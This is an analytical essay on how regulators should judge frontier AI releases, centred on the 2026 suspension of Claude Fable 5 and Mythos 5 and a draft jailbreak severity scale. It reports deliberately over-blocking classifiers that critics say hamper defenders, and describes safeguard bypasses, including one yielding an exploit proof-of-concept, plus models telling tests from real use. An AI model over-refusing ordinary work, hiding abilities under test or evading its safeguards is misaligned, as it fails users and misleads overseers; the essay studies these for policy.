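# What standard regulators should apply before a frontier AI model with security-relevant capabilities is released

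## What a regulator has to decide before a launch

In a pre-release review, a government or the company that built an AI model decides whether other people may use it, on what conditions and on what evidence. These reviews mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The main misuses that reviewers worry about are attacks on computer systems and the making of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The subject became urgent in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Almost every review raises the question of whether the new model adds a danger or people can already do the same things with existing systems.

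### Models, products and software flaws

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. As the state of the art advances, a model can drop out of this category even though its abilities, and any harm they permit, are unchanged.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training. The public normally uses a product built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product combining several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers also add safeguards, which are measures to stop people from misusing a released model. These include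 training the model itself to refuse certain requests and placing filters, monitoring and access limits around it. Users sometimes get past all of these with a jailbreak, a prompting technique such as rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

A regulator can test the bare model to measure what it is capable of, or test the finished product to measure how much of that capability users can access. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) assesses the whole product, including its tools and interface. That seems right for a service that runs on the developer's own computers. It works less well for cases such as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot recall the models, so the regulator is in effect approving the bare model.

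Several recent cases involve AI's skill at finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider make it do things its owner never intended. Attackers and defenders look for them in much the same way. They read the code, guess where it will break, and test the guess by feeding the program an input. A defender then writes a repair, while an attacker writes a program to exploit the flaw. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent (a model set up to act over many steps with software tools), found a critical memory flaw in a widely used database engine, of a type that can give an attacker control of a machine. In a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and some that they had not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, describes both results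 and leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more from such tools. A request rarely reveals the purpose behind it, so a filter strict enough to stop every attacker will also hamper defenders. Some developers have responded by restricting sensitive products to organisations they have vetted.

### From trigger to consequence

People debating release tend to conflate four questions: what triggers a review of a model, what its developer must then show, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the model fails.

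The trigger is what brings a model under review, such as the computing power used to train it or its score on a capability test. The release standard is what the developer must then show before releasing the model. Companies' own safety policies already separate the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a capability threshold followed by a threshold for acceptable deployment. Meta's example of a triggering capability is PhD-level proficiency in biology, where this could help someone develop a biological weapon. A model with that proficiency might still be fit for release if its safeguards work.

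A trigger can be crude, because a false alarm leads only to a review, but it causes problems when it is used as a release standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk, not a measure of it, because they capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that determine whether harm follows, such as who the likely attackers are. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model can hack, but not what attackers could already do without it.

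A regulator can compare a model with existing ones at either stage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the comparison to set the depth of review. Open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while releases well below the frontier would get a simplified evaluation. This is a much more modest use of the comparison than approving a release because similar models exist.

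Other industries mostly let a public authority decide how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers have largely written and applied their own thresholds. A government body can also test models without having any power to stop a launch. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government, and in November 2024 it published a pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

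A developer whose model fails the standard can add safeguards and have it reassessed, hold back the launch, or recall the model if it is already on the market, so failure need not lead to a ban. A model released with open weights cannot be recalled, which makes the decision before release far more important.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model, without comparison to anything else. This is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. Mature industries set limits in roughly these terms. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

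Nobody can yet write such a number for a frontier model with much confidence. Engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor fails, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list. Catastrophes are also rare and depend heavily on context, which is why Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk generally easier to measure. Marginal risk is a difference between two worlds:

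**marginal risk = expected harm with the model released − expected harm in the baseline world**

The baseline is the world without the release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to measure added risk against a baseline. Analysts break an attack scenario into parts and estimate each part for a world in which nobody uses language models, drawing on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. They then estimate how much risk the use of language models adds. The method works less well for scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because those have no baseline without AI.

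Much of the evidence on marginal risk comes from studies of uplift, which is how much better a person performs a dangerous task with the model than with the tools they already had. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the comparison is typically with information from internet searches, but suggests that comparing a new language model with other available ones could be valuable. Uplift alone does not determine marginal risk, because even a large uplift may add little harm if the people who receive it still cannot obtain the materials for a weapon. The number of people matters too, and a small uplift may add a lot of harm if thousands of criminals receive it.

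The choice of baseline is less settled than the formula suggests. Williams and colleagues list several in use or under discussion:

- human performance on the same task;
- the world at an earlier date, for instance with only the models available in 2023;
- the company's own previous model;
- a competitor's model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines for marginal risk into those that exclude modern AI and those that include the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean.

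An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose criminals in some country would break into 100 hospital networks a year if nobody had AI models. They would break into 130 with last year's models available, 148 with every current rival model available, and 150 if the new model were released as well. The regulator permits any release that adds no more than 10 break-ins a year.

| Baseline world | Break-ins in that world | Break-ins with the new model released | Marginal risk | Result |
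|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 100 | 150 | 50 | Fails |
| Last year's models | 130 | 150 | 20 | Fails |
| All rival models now available | 148 | 150 | 2 | Passes |

The model and the total of 150 break-ins are the same in every row. The bottom row comes closest to the effect of the regulator's own decision, because a refusal would prevent two break-ins and leave the other 148. But if developers then release five more models, each adding nine break-ins to the number already occurring when it is released, every model passes and the total rises to 195. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed at an earlier date would detect this increase, but it would also attribute to each new developer the effects of other developers' releases and of changes unrelated to AI. People disagree about whether company safety policies should include rivals' models in the baseline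 at all.

The limit should be a number of break-ins, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, for example, that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can block a model that adds no danger or allow the release of one that does. Both mistakes are easy to make because marginal risk is often a small difference between two large and uncertain estimates. If each hospital figure could be off by 10 independently of the other, the marginal risk of 2 in the bottom row could be anywhere from −18 to 22. Part of the method's appeal is that errors affecting both worlds equally cancel out, but uncertainty about what attackers would do with a new model doesn't cancel, because it affects only the world where the model is released.

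Testing adds its own errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Most evaluations also still do not compare models systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, so a regulator may have a reliable score for the new model without knowing how much it adds to what those tools can already do.

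When a regulator wrongly blocks a model, the developer loses sales and defenders lose a tool. Suppose hospitals would have used the new model to close holes that account for 15 break-ins a year. The total with the model released would then be 135 break-ins a year, and the model's marginal risk against rival models would be −13, so releasing it would make hospitals safer. The patients harmed by the refusal would probably never learn of it. If the regulator wrongly approves a model, the resulting attacks harm people, many of whom never used it, while the developer keeps the revenue. Officials may find it easier to defend a refusal whose victims nobody can name than a release that ends in a visible attack, whereas a company deciding for itself has an incentive to release.

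No standard can eliminate both wrongful releases and wrongful refusals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to leave a safety margin for uncertain tests and for safeguards that may fail. A wider margin reduces wrongful releases but increases wrongful refusals. A middle option is to release a model with conditions. Several companies did this in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

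### Approval, disclosure and liability

Under prior approval, a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees, as with new medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that this suits frontier AI because developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and an approval process can require them to share that knowledge. Prior approval also exposes the regulator most directly to the consequences of wrongly refusing a release.

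Under disclosure duties, the company decides whether to release the model but must publish or report its tests and safety practices. These duties cost less, but Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose giving independent auditors access to non-public information.

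Liability works through the courts after someone has been harmed. It doesn't require officials to predict harm, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. But it is a weak protection against the largest catastrophes, because it depends on tracing the harm to a model and on the defendant being able to pay. The baseline question also applies here, because a developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded with someone else's model. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions reject that kind of defence where several parties contributed to the same injury.

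## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, when no US law required companies to get approval for a new AI model. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force both offline. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The dispute that followed was largely about whether the reported danger was specific to Fable or common to models already on sale.

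### From release to shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was the public version. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class "present significant risks", but that its safeguards were now robust enough for a general release.

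Those safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. It calls this a safety margin, because a user who gets just past the limit of what is blocked should still be some way from anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours on testing before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of behaviour.

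It is unclear whether the US government had agreed to the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source on the company's side, who said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Parts of the government were already uneasy. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

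Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

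Two accounts of the Friday differ, though both could be true. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. By about 10 pm Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

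### Restoration and its conditions

After two weeks of negotiation, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the controls on Fable and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos again. Restoring the less protected model first makes sense if the department was worried about who would use it, because officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

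Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

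In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It had begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

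Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, and their exact terms are not public, so another company planning a launch could learn little from the settlement about what it would have to show.

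### What the bypass yielded

Almost everything the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable had refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. With the bypass, it repaired the flaws, which required finding them. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs.

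Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, to understand a flaw and confirm that a repair works, but an attacker could use one as a starting point. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on these demonstrations.

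Moussouris concluded that the report showed ordinary defensive work and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Her reading is the best outside evidence on what the report contained, but it is weaker evidence on what else the same technique might have unlocked, because she was judging a document and does not describe running her own tests.

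Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report. Their signatures therefore show what many practitioners think about AI models and defence in general, but provide little evidence about the bypass.

### Anthropic's test against other models

On 12 June Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and could do so without a bypass. It gave a fuller result on 30 June, after running its own tests. Many less capable models could identify the flaws in the Amazon report, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. The company named these models:

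| Model | Developer | Found the same flaws | Produced the same demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
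| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot (China) | Yes | Yes |

A model listed as "not named" may still have succeeded, because Anthropic introduced both lists with "including". The announcement gives the results in two sentences and omits the prompts, the number of attempts, the amount of help each model received and the text of the Amazon report, so nobody could repeat the test from what Anthropic published.

The result is still believable. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the letter names GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi as able to reproduce them. If the baseline includes all current rival models, the particular outputs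 in the Amazon report added almost nothing.

The test doesn't show how much further the technique could have gone. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, inexpensive model, and any task it can complete is too easy to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Some of the flaws were also in public catalogues, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Mythos worries officials because it can find previously unknown flaws and chain several of them into a working attack. Even if the technique obtained nothing valuable in the test, it would still be important to know whether it could unlock those abilities.

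Anthropic says that the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability and got through only requests in the safety margin, where its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. That may well be right, but the company was judging its own product while the product was off the market, and it described no experiment testing the technique on harder tasks.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has no product to sell, and its judgement covers the safeguards as a whole. But the public has only one sentence about it, in Anthropic's own announcement, with no results or methods. If the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is also hard to see why the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, had to stop the release.

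The repair is also puzzling. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own results, can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For the outputs in the Amazon report, the fix mostly moves the user from one capable model to another. It reduces risk only if the technique could have produced something worse than those outputs.

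Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on the company's own software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable kept about half of its lead over that model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the loss falls on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers keep using other models.

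### Export law as a power of recall

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind the June order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also administers a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. If BIS sees an unacceptable risk of this, it can tell a particular company that it needs a licence.

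Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. It is private, takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

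Lutnick's stated ground was the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he did not support it with facts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he never explained which military intelligence uses the models would serve, or why a rule about certain countries justified a worldwide restriction.

The order concerned foreigners, but it also shut out Americans because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, since an address indicates a rough location but not citizenship or residence status. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect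 immediately.

Peter Swire, a law and privacy scholar who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that blocking everyone, including Americans, was the administration's "real goal". If so, the department recalled AI products under a law that doesn't mention any power to do so.

Lawyers disagree about whether using Fable is an export. A user sends and receives text, and the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

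The department could reply that access amounts to a transfer because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because BIS has previously said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face and suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

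Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the procedure before a House committee in July. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Kessler also denied that the decision rested on a phone call, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that assessment was CAISI's function.

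Kessler's answer covered the rules for is-informed letters but not the emerging technology provision, which Lutnick had also invoked. Four House members, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). One was whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets for controls on emerging technology.

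### Acting fast on incomplete evidence

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own statement that the underlying system was dangerous and that only the safeguards made it fit for the public. A working bypass undermined that justification. On 12 June officials could not know how far the bypass reached, and finding out would take days or weeks. During that time, anyone who discovered the same technique could use it on a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials can restore access to a model, as they did after 18 days, but they cannot undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology with both civilian and military uses.

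Officials may also have had more alarming information. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it. If the suspicion was correct, waiting for a full evaluation would have been reckless, but the public record offers little support for it.

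Even a suspension that officials can reverse can do harm, however, because defenders lose the model too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials see a 5% chance that a bypass unlocks everything the underlying model can do, and expect 200 extra break-ins over the next 18 days if it does. Suspending the model prevents 10 break-ins on average. If defenders would have used the model to prevent 15 in the same period, the suspension makes things worse. At a 20% chance, it prevents 40 and is clearly right. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody had measured on 12 June. Pausing the release while CAISI measured it would have been defensible.

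Lutnick's order is harder to defend on those terms. It covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use and which never depended on the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. Officials and their allies also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks emphasised the bypass, Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. All of these may have played a part, but a company trying to comply needs to know which problem to solve.

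Critics called the order arbitrary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should oversee truly dangerous models, but objects that this decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter". Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, but complained that this order met none of the conditions it would attach to such a power.

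The administration's history with Anthropic adds to the suspicion. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic specifically or came from "extreme national-security hawkery". It would have been much easier to judge whether the order was retaliation if it had been based on a published threshold.

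One official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would need to go through the administration. Nobody has said publicly how officials measure that bar. The four House members asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

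### The standard each side implied

The government's position implied that once someone demonstrates a bypass in a model at or above the Mythos bar, the developer must fix it or withdraw the model. Under this rule, it hardly matters what the bypass has produced so far, because the bypass itself shows that the safeguards can fail. Officials can apply the rule quickly, without waiting for an attack. But developers do not know how to build a model that resists every jailbreak, and Anthropic warned that applying such a standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The rule would also give any company with skilled testers a way to take a rival's product off the market.

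The department accepted less, allowing Fable back with a filter against one known technique even though Anthropic said openly that people would find others. In practice, the company had to fix the reported bypass and cooperate on future releases, but it did not have to show that Fable was secure against bypasses in general.

Anthropic's implied rule was that a bypass justifies a recall only if it gives people something they can't already get elsewhere. In its 12 June statement, the company described the findings disclosed to it as harmless or as providing "no Mythos-specific uplift". This is a marginal-risk standard that compares a model with every other model now available. It avoids recalling a model over something that Kimi K2.7 will also do, and on the evidence about the Amazon report it gives the more sensible answer.

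But this baseline permits risk creep, and the baseline may rise quickly. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) assumes that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind, and says that better supporting software already gives some of them similar abilities. Once several rivals reach the level of Mythos, even a complete failure of Fable's safeguards would add little risk by this measure.

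Anthropic and its defenders disagree about how far other models have caught up. The open letter says that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, while Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Even a universal jailbreak of Fable would have changed little if the letter is right. But if Anthropic is right, the case for releasing Fable depends on its safeguards, and officials had good reason to take a bypass seriously until someone had tested its limits.

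The most useful test would have been for someone other than Anthropic to try the bypass on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can complete. If the bypass had worked, the suspension would have been justified under either standard, while repeated failures would have supported lifting it quickly. CAISI was well placed to run this test, but Anthropic described CAISI's verdict in one sentence and didn't say whether CAISI had run it.

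## A draft scale for how serious a safeguard bypass is

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July 2026 Anthropic published an early version of a scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is drafting with other companies. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

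Withdrawing a model over any working bypass, as the government did in June, is hard to sustain if every model has bypasses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A severity scale would let a regulator base its response on what a jailbreak gives an attacker, not just on the fact that it exists.

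### Four scores and a level

Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes. One is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out what works, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

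Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A jailbreak that works with a single prompt scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. This score reflects the skill needed with language models, while capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

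Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step for techniques that a standard red team (testers who play the attacker) would find.

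Scorers add the four numbers, and the total gives an initial level. Adding is reasonable if the scales are logarithmic, because it then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, much as analysts multiply severity by probability. But a zero doesn't cancel the other scores, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still reach a high total by being broad, easy and well known. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

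Scorers may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic's examples of jailbreaks that justify raising it are one with no near-term fix, one that becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks, and one that yields a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Raising the level in the last case compensates for the breadth axis, on which a technique that found one catastrophic flaw and nothing else would score 0. Not allowing scorers to lower the level makes sense if developers score their own models, since a developer usually has more reason to argue for a lower rating than a higher one.

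Mitchell gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

### An invented jailbreak, scored twice

This example uses Anthropic's axes and rules, but the points and cut-offs are invented. Each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a total of 1 to 4 means CJS-1, 5 to 8 means CJS-2, 9 to 12 means CJS-3 and anything higher means CJS-4. In January a tester disguises her requests as a code review and gets a model to write exploits for two common kinds of flaw in web applications. By July somebody has refined the trick into one prompt and posted it online, but several widely available models now write the same exploits for anyone who asks.

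| Axis | January | Points | July | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Saves an expert a day per exploit, but half the exploits fail | 2 | Other models write the same exploits | 0 |
| Breadth | Two kinds of flaw | 1 | Two kinds of flaw | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Careful wording and about 20 attempts | 1 | One prompt, first attempt | Not scored |
| Discoverability | A standard red team would find it | 2 | Public | Not scored |
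| Level | Total of 6 | CJS-2 | Scoring stops | CJS-0 |

If one of the January exploits had worked against an unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use, the scorers could have raised the level to CJS-3. Without the stopping rule, the jailbreak would have scored 1 for breadth and 4 each for ease and discoverability in July. That total of 9 would have raised its rating to CJS-3 even though it no longer gave attackers anything new.

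The stopping rule also lets a one-point difference in scoring move the rating by several levels. Suppose another scorer judges in July that the other models are slightly worse at writing these exploits, and gives 1 point for capability gain instead of 0. The total becomes 10 and the level rises from CJS-0 to CJS-3. The ban on lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because the scorers disagree before any level has been set. A developer who wants a low rating would do best to argue that other developers' tools are just as capable.

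### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates a moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j 2, a component of many Java programs. The flaw lets attackers run virtually any code on an affected machine. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

Anthropic describes three versions of a jailbreak that leads a model to find this flaw, and the model does the same thing in all three. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. Capability gain and severity are both high in these versions. The third is set today, when the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

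Log4Shell scores 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its own. The two scores differ because CVSS rates the flaw, while CJS rates what a jailbroken model adds for someone who wants to exploit it. A regulator would be wrong to read CJS-0 as "harmless". A US government review board warned that Log4Shell would remain a risk "for years to come", as ReversingLabs reported, and an attack on an unpatched machine does the same damage whichever tool the attacker used.

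The scale's zero point also depends on who the attacker is. A scanner can show a novice that a server is vulnerable, but a chatbot can explain what to do next. Anthropic's description of capability gain requires help that is useful to experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into mediocre attackers might score low. That is defensible if the worst attacks come from experts, but it would be a poor choice for a regulator worried about ordinary crime against small hospitals and local councils.

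### Flaws that other models can find

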